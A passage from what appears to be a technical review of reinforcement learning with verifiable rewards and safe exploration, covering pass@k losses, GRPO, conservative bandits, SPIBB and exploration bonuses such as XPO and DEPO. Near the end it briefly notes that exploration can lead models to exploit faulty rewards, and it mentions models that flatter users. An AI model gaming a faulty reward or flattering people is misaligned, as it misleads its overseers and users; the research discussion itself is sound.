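A problem that yields no successes gives the model nothing to learn from, but this alone would not make the model worse at it. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, attribute the losses to *negative interference*, in which learning to solve one problem makes correct solutions to others less likely. All problems share the same network weights. For a small update,

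change in the log probability of another solution ≈ learning rate × similarity × score of the sampled solution.

The similarity is positive if the same weight changes make both solutions more likely, and negative if a change that makes one more likely makes the other less likely. Problems the model already solves frequently supply most of the successes, so they determine most of the updates. Correct solutions to harder problems then become less likely, appear less often in the samples and have even less influence on later updates. Nguyen and colleagues call this a winner-take-all effect. In their experiments, pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 training steps, while single-attempt accuracy kept rising. Checkpoints with more interference also had larger drops in pass@128, which supports the explanation but does not prove causation.

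Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes reason in computer code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and reinforcement learning gradually replaced code with it, even on the Minerva benchmark, where code had worked better. The share of Minerva problems that the smallest model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 70.7% to 65.1%, although its single-attempt accuracy rose from 16.8% to 24.0%.

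The usual safeguards did not prevent these losses. Clipping limits how far an update can change the probability of the sampled solutions, but has little effect on solutions outside the sample. The common form of the KL penalty is also weak here because it averages over the new model's answers. If the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time, a new model that drops it entirely adds only 0.01 to the KL divergence. Forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers, would become infinite. The common form therefore penalizes a model much more for adopting a rare answer than for abandoning one.

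Nguyen and colleagues propose a method called SELF, which uses forward KL and trains only on problems where the model's default answer is wrong. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME of 2025:

| Training | One attempt | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 67.6% |
| GRPO | 14.1% | 58.6% |
| SELF | 14.6% | 72.0% |

The test has only 30 problems, so GRPO's loss amounts to about three problems. SELF also makes two changes at once, and this comparison doesn't show which of them matters.

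Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a related explanation, *primacy bias*, which is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They began with handwritten digits because they could control all the training data. They pretrained a network on data in which some digits were rare, then applied GRPO. Coverage shrank in the pretrained network but not in one that started from random weights. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

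One test of whether language models stay near their starting point compared each trained model with an approximation that assumes every change in a weight has a fixed, proportional effect on the output. The approximation is accurate only if training has left the model's internal features mostly unchanged. The KL divergence between model and approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with supervised fine-tuning. The models were public releases that differed in their data, so the comparison was not controlled, but the very large gap suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changed how the models used features they already had.

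### Solving what the starting model could not

In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues found that the choice of training problems matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on either all the problems in a mathematics dataset, only the easy ones, or only the hard ones. They left out problems that were still unsolved at the end of training. The table shows pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
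|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems produces small improvements. But when the team extended this training to 2,048 steps, pass@128 rose steadily on the test problems that the original model had never solved. Any model would solve a few of these by luck, since the team selected them because the original model had failed them, but training on all the problems did not produce the same rise. Pass@128 on the full tests fell because the model was forgetting how to solve easier problems.

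Mathematics benchmarks cannot show whether a solution was new, because nobody knows exactly what was in the model's pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a language of 20 letters, each of which can stand for certain short strings. If c stands for ae and a stands for bc, the string bae can shrink to bc and then to a. They pretrained a network on chains of single replacements, some shrinking the string and some expanding it. They then used GRPO, with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), to train the network to reduce a long string to a given letter.

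The network had only 256 tokens for each solution. A step-by-step solution fits within this limit at the lowest of five difficulty levels. Each higher level adds a step, so the network has to find a shortcut. Even with 1,024 attempts, the pretrained network solved 62.5% of the problems at the lowest level, 18.75% and 6.25% at the next two, and none at the top two. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at the top levels within 16 attempts.

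The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the network could have earned it with illegal steps. The team knew every rule, so they could check each step. Early in training, most steps were the single steps from pretraining. By about 12,500 iterations, legal shortcuts such as bae to a had become more common than single steps. Later, the network also began to carry out independent steps at once. It kept reusing the shortcuts it had found, and illegal steps remained rare.

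Imitating successful solutions worked less well. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the network also writes its own solutions, but it then learns to copy the successful ones and ignores the failures. It improved faster at first but then leveled off, and it used many more illegal steps. GRPO does better because it compares successes with failures. It encourages a kind of step if

share of successes that contain it − share of failures that contain it

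is positive. Suppose two of four solutions succeed, and an illegal step appears in one success and both failures. The difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO discourages the step, while rejection fine-tuning copies it along with the rest of the successful solution.

The network learned shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining data included long runs of shrinking steps. In a control experiment, the data contained just as many shrinking steps but in shorter runs, and the network learned far fewer shortcuts.

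Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, simplify logical circuits. For example, "B xor B" is always false, so "A xor (B xor B)" is simply A. They replaced the names of the operations with meaningless symbols, taught the model to remove one operation at a time and set a limit of 128 tokens. At the four levels that required shortcuts, the starting model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, and every step in those solutions was valid.

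The model had learned operations rather than particular strings, since the variable names changed from problem to problem. It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X on seven of nine circuits, though training had never required that shortcut. But it never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X on the 11 circuits where that was possible, a shortcut with a different structure from the ones it had practiced.

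A model can learn individual operations without being able to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Qu then applied the same GRPO training to each model, either directly or after a short round of fine-tuning on examples of combined operations. The table shows pass@64 before and after GRPO.

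| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18% → 48% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 50% | 63% → 99% | 99% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 7% → 32% | 53% → 97% |

Gemma rose from 0% to 50%, but Qu found that even before GRPO it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six only once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. These rare successes were apparently enough to start the improvement.

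### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because success on easier problems can teach a model skills it needs for harder ones. In the invented language, 60% of the training problems were at the lowest level, where the pretrained network already had some success, and none were at the top two. The network could learn shortcuts on problems that gave it rewards, then use several of them on a problem it had never solved. The two Qwen models in Qu's experiment had no such starting point. To judge what RLVR can achieve, a developer should therefore check whether the model sometimes solves related problems, as well as how often it solves the hardest ones.

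Whether training appears to expand or shrink what a model can solve also depends on the test. Suppose a model loses the ability to solve 5% of the problems it could solve before training and learns to solve 30% of those it could not. On a test of 100 problems where it could already solve 90, it loses 4.5 and gains 3. On a test where it could solve 20, it loses 1 and gains 24. The same training would look like shrinkage on familiar mathematics and expansion on unfamiliar puzzles, which is how *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* explains the conflict in the literature.

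Longer training can increase both the gains and the losses. The shortcuts in the invented language took thousands of iterations to become common, so a shorter experiment would have missed them. But when Wu and colleagues tracked DAPO training on a small DeepSeek model, pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. Between steps 30 and 300, the number of questions lost grew from 22 to 61, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. More training of the same kind would probably not have reversed this.

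The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Under a strict definition, a new solution must have had a probability of exactly zero before training, and language models almost never learn one by any method. A looser definition requires only that the starting model would not produce the solution in 1,024 attempts. The shortcuts are new in this sense, even though they consist of familiar steps. The looser definition is more useful to someone using the model, because a solution that appears once in a million attempts rarely helps in practice.

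None of these findings establishes a limit on what language models can do. Most of the models studied had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and models of late 2026 have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Those proofs do not show whether reinforcement learning was responsible, because pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and large numbers of attempts could also have contributed.

### From mathematics to habits and values

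None of these experiments measured a model's values, but the dependence on sampling should apply to values too, because a reward can reinforce only behavior the model sometimes shows. For example, if a model never contradicts its users, raters never see a polite correction to reward.

For most habits, however, the alternative is probably not so rare. A model that flatters its users can usually criticize their work when asked. Changing such a habit is therefore more like the graph-coloring puzzles, where training made an occasional success routine, than like the problems the starting model never solved. It is harder to find a reward that favors the better behavior. Qwen's switch from code to ordinary language shows how a model can lose a useful habit because the habit earned less reward on the training problems.

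Questions about values often have no single correct answer, so a loss of variety matters more there than in mathematics. They also have no answer key. Some developers already train models on mathematics without one, by rewarding each answer that matches the majority of the model's own attempts. The starting model's behavior then determines both the samples and the reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B solved seven of them at least once in 16 attempts. Afterward, it solved two on every attempt and never solved the other 28. Its average accuracy barely changed, from 6.9% to 6.7%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that the model could no longer solve five of the problems.

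## Ways to try new actions at bounded risk

The surest way to end lock-in is to collect data on actions the incumbent system rarely or never takes. Some of those actions will be worse than the usual ones, so a developer has to decide how much loss to accept and who should bear it.

### Small randomization

The simplest method is a lottery. Suppose the clinic gives B to ten randomly chosen patients in every 1,000 and otherwise follows the lower-confidence-bound rule with L = 1. If A and B succeed at their true rates, the scores develop as follows:

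| New patients | Records of A | Score of A | Records of B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.568 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 1,000 | 1,990 | 0.578 | 14 | 0.518 |
| 2,000 | 2,980 | 0.582 | 24 | 0.588 |

The clinic switches to B after two rounds if B is ahead by then. That requires at least 16 of B's 20 new patients to recover, which has a 63% chance. After a third round, the chance that B is ahead rises to 76%. At the doctors' old rate of trying B, the switch took about 5,000 patients.

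If B's true rate is 30%, the 20 trials lead to about six fewer recoveries, and the chance that the clinic adopts B by mistake is less than one in 100,000. If the rate is 80%, the trials lead to about four more recoveries, and switching to B then adds about 200 for every 1,000 patients.

The clinic should also record each patient's chance of receiving each treatment. Suppose it sees 1,000 severely ill and 1,000 mildly ill patients, and B cures 60% of the first group and all of the second, or 80% overall. The clinic gives B to 2% of the severely ill and 1% of the mildly ill. Of the 30 patients on B, 22 recover, or 73%. Dividing each recovery by the patient's chance of getting B corrects this. The 12 severely ill patients who recover count 50 times each and the 10 mildly ill ones 100 times each, for a total of 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. The correction removes the kind of confounding that misled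 the learners trained on sepsis records, as long as the lottery alone decides which patients with the same recorded severity get B.

A lottery works poorly when there are many alternatives. If the clinic split its ten trials per 1,000 patients among 100 drugs, it would need 200,000 patients to try each drug 20 times. Sequences of treatments are even harder to test, because a 1% lottery at each of three visits produces any particular series of three unusual treatments only once in a million patients. Deciding when to stop is also hard. If the clinic never ends the lottery for a drug with a 30% success rate, it keeps losing three recoveries per 1,000 patients, but if it stops after a few unlucky results, it may abandon a good drug.

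### A budget for losses

A conservative bandit adjusts the number of trials to what the system can afford. A *bandit* problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the option it chose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind its usual revenue. For the clinic, the equivalent rule is that after any number of patients t,

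expected recoveries so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × success rate of A,

where α is the share the clinic is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the *budget*. With α at 1%, each patient on A adds 0.006 to the budget, and a trial of a treatment that never works takes 0.594 from it. After 99 patients on A, the clinic can therefore afford one trial, even if the trial is certain to fail. In 1,000 patients that makes ten trials, which leaves 594 expected recoveries instead of 600, exactly 99%.

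For each patient, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates an upper and a lower bound on each treatment's success rate.
2. It finds the treatment with the highest upper bound.
3. It gives that treatment if the budget would stay at zero or above even with every uncertain rate at its lower bound. Otherwise it gives A.

Good results allow more trials. Once the clinic is confident that B works at least 30% of the time, it can run 20 trials per 1,000 patients instead of ten. Once B's lower bound passes 59.4%, trials no longer use up the budget. Reaching that point takes about 24 patients on B with the 1/√n penalty, or about 1,200 with the simplest bound that Wu and colleagues give, assuming two alternatives and a 5% chance of error.

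They prove that, with high probability, the constraint holds at every step and the algorithm still learns which option is best. The price is an additional loss that, ignoring logarithms, is at most proportional to

number of alternatives ÷ (α × success rate of A).

Reducing α from 10% to 1% makes this term ten times as large. In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an additional loss of roughly this size. If α is zero, giving A adds nothing to the budget, so the clinic can try B only if it is already confident that B is at least as good. The lock-in argument then applies again.

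In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues extend the method to decisions that depend on the features of each case. If rewards are a weighted sum of those features, the number of times their algorithm falls back on the incumbent is bounded, however long it runs. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same kind of budget check to sequences of decisions and notes that no learner can meet the stricter ideal of never performing worse than the incumbent.

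The budget limits expected losses, so a run of bad luck can still push actual results below 99%. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives. Both versions constrain only the total, so the clinic could build up its budget with patients from the east of the city and use all of it on trials in the west. Separate budgets would prevent this, but the clinic would then run few trials in a small group and learn slowly about that group. An average also counts a death the same as any other failure, so trials that might kill patients need a separate limit.

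### Falling back on the incumbent

A stricter approach requires evidence of improvement before any change. In *high-confidence policy improvement*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues helped develop in 2015, a developer trains a candidate policy and tests it on separate data. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies this approach to self-driving cars. Its system replaces the current policy only if a lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance.

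In the clinic, the lower bound for B is 0.25 and the estimate for A is 0.6, so the clinic keeps A. Treating more patients with A will not change this. A conservative bandit can try B because the clinic can tolerate a failure, but the high-confidence test requires evidence that the clinic can get only by trying B. Even the lottery would fail the test, since nobody can show in advance that giving B to 1% of patients is better than giving it to none.

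The test also needs a lot of data when treatment takes many steps because, as with the diabetes policies, few records match the candidate policy's decisions at every visit.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that copies the incumbent's probability for each action with fewer than a set number of records. It gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions. With a threshold of ten records, only A has enough, so the new policy gives B to 0.4% of patients and C to 0.1%, exactly as the doctors did.

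Copying the doctors also keeps their occasional trials of B. After about 1,500 more patients, B has ten records, and the clinic can give it to nearly everyone if its observed success rate is above A's, which is about 90% likely. Otherwise, SPIBB gives B to nobody and the clinic is locked in. A higher threshold makes this mistake less likely but takes longer to reach. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would require a threshold of about 4,400 records, which the clinic would reach after about 1.1 million patients. Developers use much lower thresholds in practice, such as ten in the experiments of *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019).

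Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may choose poorly recorded actions less often than the incumbent did, but never more often. It did better than the original in most of their experiments, although it has no guarantee. It is riskier for repeated retraining. If two or fewer of B's first four patients had recovered, the variant would have dropped B immediately, and there is an 18% chance of this even if B's true recovery rate is 80%. They suggest that the original may be preferable when a system learns from several batches of data, because it keeps exploring.

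SPIBB therefore preserves whatever exploration the incumbent did, but adds none. If the doctors had always given A, the new policy would too. Poor record-keeping can have the same effect. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves that SPIBB can still be safe when the developer has to estimate the incumbent's probabilities from the log. But with simple counting, a treatment that happens to be missing from the log gets a probability of zero, and the clinic stops giving it.

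### Lending and hiring

To overcome selective labels, a bank has to approve some applicants it would normally reject. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2020) shows that a lender can remain stuck with a poor rule if it applies a strict cutoff and retrains on the applicants it approved. The paper recommends policies that give every applicant some chance of approval and divide each outcome by that chance when learning. In one version, the lender approves everyone above the cutoff and holds a lottery among the rest, so nobody loses a loan because of the experiment.

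A lottery among all rejected applicants can be expensive. In the earlier lending example, each repaid loan earns 0.2 and each default costs 0.8. Fifty loans to applicants with a 75% chance of repaying would therefore lose 2.5 on average, while 50 loans to applicants with a 20% chance would lose 30. To limit such losses, *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2022) restricts trials to applicants not too far below the approval threshold. If these applicants repay more often than predicted, the lender can start approving them routinely and then test the next group down.

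The saving depends on the accuracy of the predictions that the trials are meant to check. In Valdrighi and colleagues' two-point example, the model was so wrong about the rejected applicants that trials just below the threshold would have missed them. A lender that suspects errors this large has to approve a few applicants far below the threshold, at a higher expected cost for each.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) applies a similar idea to résumé screening, using records from a large American company. Its algorithm ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired plus a bonus for uncertainty, so applicants unlike those the company usually interviewed get a larger bonus. The clinic's pessimistic rule did the opposite, penalizing the west of the city for having few records.

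The candidates the algorithm selected had higher estimated hiring rates than those the company's recruiters selected, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. A conventional algorithm without the bonus also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. However, the team worked from past records, so it had to estimate how applicants the company never interviewed would have done. Being hired also shows only that interviewers liked a candidate, and their judgment may be biased.

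### Who bears the risk

In a trial, some people take a risk partly for the benefit of others. The 20 patients who get B in the clinic's lottery may do worse than they would have on A, and those who die cannot benefit from what the clinic learns. The ethical objection is that the clinic would be using these patients to produce data.

Adding up the benefits doesn't answer this objection, which rejects letting gains to later patients outweigh losses to earlier ones. If the clinic expects 10,000 more patients, switching to a better B would mean about 2,000 more recoveries, while a failed trial would mean about six fewer. The trial would raise the expected number of recoveries even if B had only a 1% chance of being better, but the earlier patients would still bear the losses.

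A better reply is that taking part may be reasonable for the patients. If B seemed equally likely to be good or bad before anyone tried it, its expected success rate after the first four patients is 69%, as calculated earlier, and a patient who wants to recover should prefer it to A. Under the less hopeful starting odds, the expected rate is 59%, about one percentage point below A's. Medical ethicists call genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better *equipoise*, and many regard it as a condition for a randomized trial. This reply doesn't apply to a loan to someone who will probably default, since a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank.

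Not testing B also exposes patients to risk. If the clinic keeps giving everyone A, then in every 100 patients, 20 who would have recovered on B will not, and nobody asked them to accept that risk either. This is a reason to test drugs that have a realistic chance of being better, such as B, but not every available drug.

Consent resolves many of the remaining cases. The clinic can hold the lottery among volunteers, although the results may not apply to patients who would have refused. Consent is not enough in bail decisions, because the people at risk include potential victims who have not consented. It also matters who receives the trials, since an uncertainty bonus directs most of them to groups with few records. In hiring, that means more interviews, which most applicants want. In medicine, the group with the least evidence about a drug's safety takes most of the risk, though it also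 has the most to gain from better data.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Language model developers can often explore at much lower risk, because a rater can judge an unusual answer before any user relies on it. Their main difficulty is finding useful answers among an enormous number of possible texts, almost all of which are nonsense.

XPO, the method that Xie and colleagues proposed after showing that online DPO can miss a better answer, changes each training round as follows:

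1. The current model writes one answer, and the reference model writes another.
2. A person or another model picks the better one.
3. The developer retrains the model with DPO, but adds a cost of α × ln(model's probability of the answer) for every answer the reference model has written so far.

The added penalty makes the reference model's usual answers less likely and others more likely. In the two-answer example, XPO would make the worse answer less likely even when that answer was compared with itself, so the better one would appear sooner. If an unfamiliar answer turns out to be bad, people reject it, and the ordinary DPO term makes it less likely again.

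Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on *coverability*, which measures how well the best possible dataset could cover all the permitted policies. If there are only two answers, a dataset with equal numbers of each covers every policy, no matter how rarely the reference model gives the better one. XPO therefore avoids the very long waits possible with online DPO. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best solution to the new objective, which may be hard when β is small. It also requires the reference model to assign some probability to every answer that a permitted policy can give.

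XPO was tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure the quality of chat answers, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO without a bonus | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO's advantage on the two chat benchmarks is about two points. Xie and colleagues caution that runs with different random seeds can differ by three or four points, so these results are encouraging but weak evidence.

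### When a bonus favors the reference model

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind several exploration bonuses. In that theory, the reward model is trained to fit people's choices and to maximize the best achievable score, where a policy's score is its average reward minus the closeness penalty. The second goal is supposed to inflate the rewards of unfamiliar answers. But the policy with the best score has to stay near the reference model, so raising the rewards of familiar answers increases the score more easily.

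Li and colleagues prove that under the usual KL penalty, such an exploration bonus does not change which policies training can produce. Under several other penalties, including forward KL, it favors answers that the reference model already gives often. Adding the bonus could therefore leave exploration unchanged or even reduce it.

This criticism mostly does not apply to XPO. The version that Xie and colleagues implemented directly lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, and their proof covers that version. Li and colleagues treat it as a special case of their corrected bonus, which encourages raising an answer's probability more strongly when the answer is rarer under the reference model. In their tests, the corrected bonus led models to sample answers that were less likely under the reference model.

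The corrected bonus helped more when good answers were rare. On a general test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat its starting version 73.1% of the time after training with DPO, 72.4% with XPO and 74.3% to 75.0% with three forms of the corrected bonus. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved an average of 56.9% of problems across three benchmarks after DPO and 61.9% to 62.8% with the corrected bonuses.

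Exploratory answers also need to be compared with answers of similar quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that comparisons with the reference model's answers give little information once the trained model is much better than the reference model. Suppose the reference model's answer has a reward of 0, the trained model's usual answer 5 and a new answer 6. People prefer the usual answer to the reference answer 99.3% of the time and the new answer to the reference answer 99.8% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to tell which of the two is better. When the two are compared directly, people prefer the new answer 73% of the time.

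SE-POPO uses one model to generate comparison answers for a while, then replaces it with the latest trained model. The KL penalty still refers to the original reference model, so only the comparisons change. The number of comparisons required by SE-POPO's guarantee grows polynomially with the range of rewards, rather than exponentially as in earlier guarantees.

### Exploring where data are thin

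A newer approach adjusts the bonus to the data that a developer already has. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each answer by the average of the language model's internal activations, and each comparison by the difference ψ between two such averages. The uncertainty of a comparison is proportional to

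√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ),

where V is a matrix that summarizes all earlier comparisons. If every kind of comparison had its own separate feature, this would be about 1/√n, the same quantity that the clinic's pessimistic rule subtracts. The difference is that similar answers share evidence, so the method doesn't have to test each possible text separately.

This method is called DEPO. The table shows its results after three rounds alongside those of POPO, the core of Chen and colleagues' method. The first two columns are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the last is for a Qwen model specialized in programming.

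| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Wins against the starting model | Medium programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 18.8% |

All three exploration methods beat DPO, though often by small margins. Too much exploration removed DEPO's advantage. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the weight of its bonus, its win rate against the starting model fell from 74.1% to 72.4%, slightly below DPO's.

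For problems with checkable answers, a developer can also reward novelty directly. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus to the reward of each solution that differs from the model's other attempts at the same problem, again measured by the model's internal activations. With the bonus, attempts get different rewards even when all of them are wrong, so GRPO can move the model toward unusual approaches before it has found a correct one.

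On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the same model did in 256 attempts after ordinary GRPO. It also avoided the losses that GRPO usually causes when the number of attempts is large. The AIME is a small test, but the method also outperformed GRPO on two larger mathematics benchmarks.

Unusual solutions are not necessarily sensible. Because GRPO rescales scores within each group, even a tiny novelty bonus can produce a full-sized update toward the strangest attempt when every attempt in the group is wrong. In a separate test, Tuyls and colleagues left the models unchanged and used novelty only to decide which solutions to check first. This helped strong models but sometimes hurt weak ones, and it failed when random sampling made many solutions incoherent. When no program can check the answers, exploration can encourage models to exploit faulty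 rewards, and they leave open how to avoid this. Data with wide coverage make reward errors matter more, and a model that searches for unfamiliar answers is also more likely to find one that the reward wrongly favors.

### Reference resets and outside demonstrations

In a *reference reset*, the developer makes the latest trained model the new reference model, as with the moving anchor described earlier. Training can then multiply an answer's odds again. With β = 0.1, a single update could raise the one-in-a-million chance of success only to about 2%, but a second update after a reset can raise it to 99.8%.

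A reset only loosens the penalty and collects no new data. If the model has never sampled a correct solution, the new reference model is no better at finding one. Even with periodic resets, the ProRL model lost more questions than it gained. Resets can also compound reward errors. If the reward overrates a bad answer by 0.5, the answer's odds grow about 148-fold in one update at β = 0.1, and about three million-fold over three updates with resets in between. Developers should test a model on separate judgments before making it the new reference, and keep the old one in case they need to go back.

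Outside demonstrations can supply actions that the system would never try. A clinic that has never stocked a drug can learn about it from another hospital's records, and a language model can learn from solutions written by people or by another model. In Qu's experiments, a few hundred examples were enough for GRPO to succeed on combined operations that Qwen3-1.7B otherwise never solved.

With demonstrations, what the first clinic learns also depends on the other hospital's patients, who may be different, and on its doctors' habits. If those doctors give the drug only to mildly ill patients, the first clinic will learn little about how it works for others. Demonstrations extend the support only to actions that somebody else has already tried, so a treatment that no hospital uses still requires a trial.

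### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on whether harm can be reversed, whether the reward is trustworthy and whether live trials are possible.

| Method | Can the developer reverse the harm? | Does it need a trusted reward? | Does it need live trials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small randomization | Not for the people in the trial, but few take part | Yes, to judge the results | Yes |
| Conservative bandit | Not for the people in the trial, but total expected loss is limited | Yes, because the budget counts rewards | Yes |
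| High-confidence improvement | Future decisions only, by restoring the old policy | Yes | No, but it may never approve a change without them |
| SPIBB | Future decisions only, by restoring the old policy | Yes, for well-recorded actions | No, but it depends on the incumbent's variety |
| Trials near a lending threshold | Partly, since a default also hurts the borrower | Yes, and repayment is fairly easy to measure | Yes |
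| Exploration bonus for a language model | Usually, if raters see the answers before users do | Yes, because the search may find its errors | New answers and judgments, but not necessarily users |
| Reference reset | Usually, if the old model is still available | Yes, because errors multiply | No, but it supplies no data |
| Outside demonstrations | Usually, by retraining without them | Less, but it needs trustworthy demonstrators | No |

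Developers can combine these methods if they apply each to the right decision. The clinic could hold a lottery to collect data on B and use the high-confidence test only to decide whether to give B to everyone. If B works 80% of the time, its lower bound would typically pass A's 60% in the third round, one round later than under the pessimistic rule. If B also had to pass the test before the clinic could hold the lottery, the trials would never begin.
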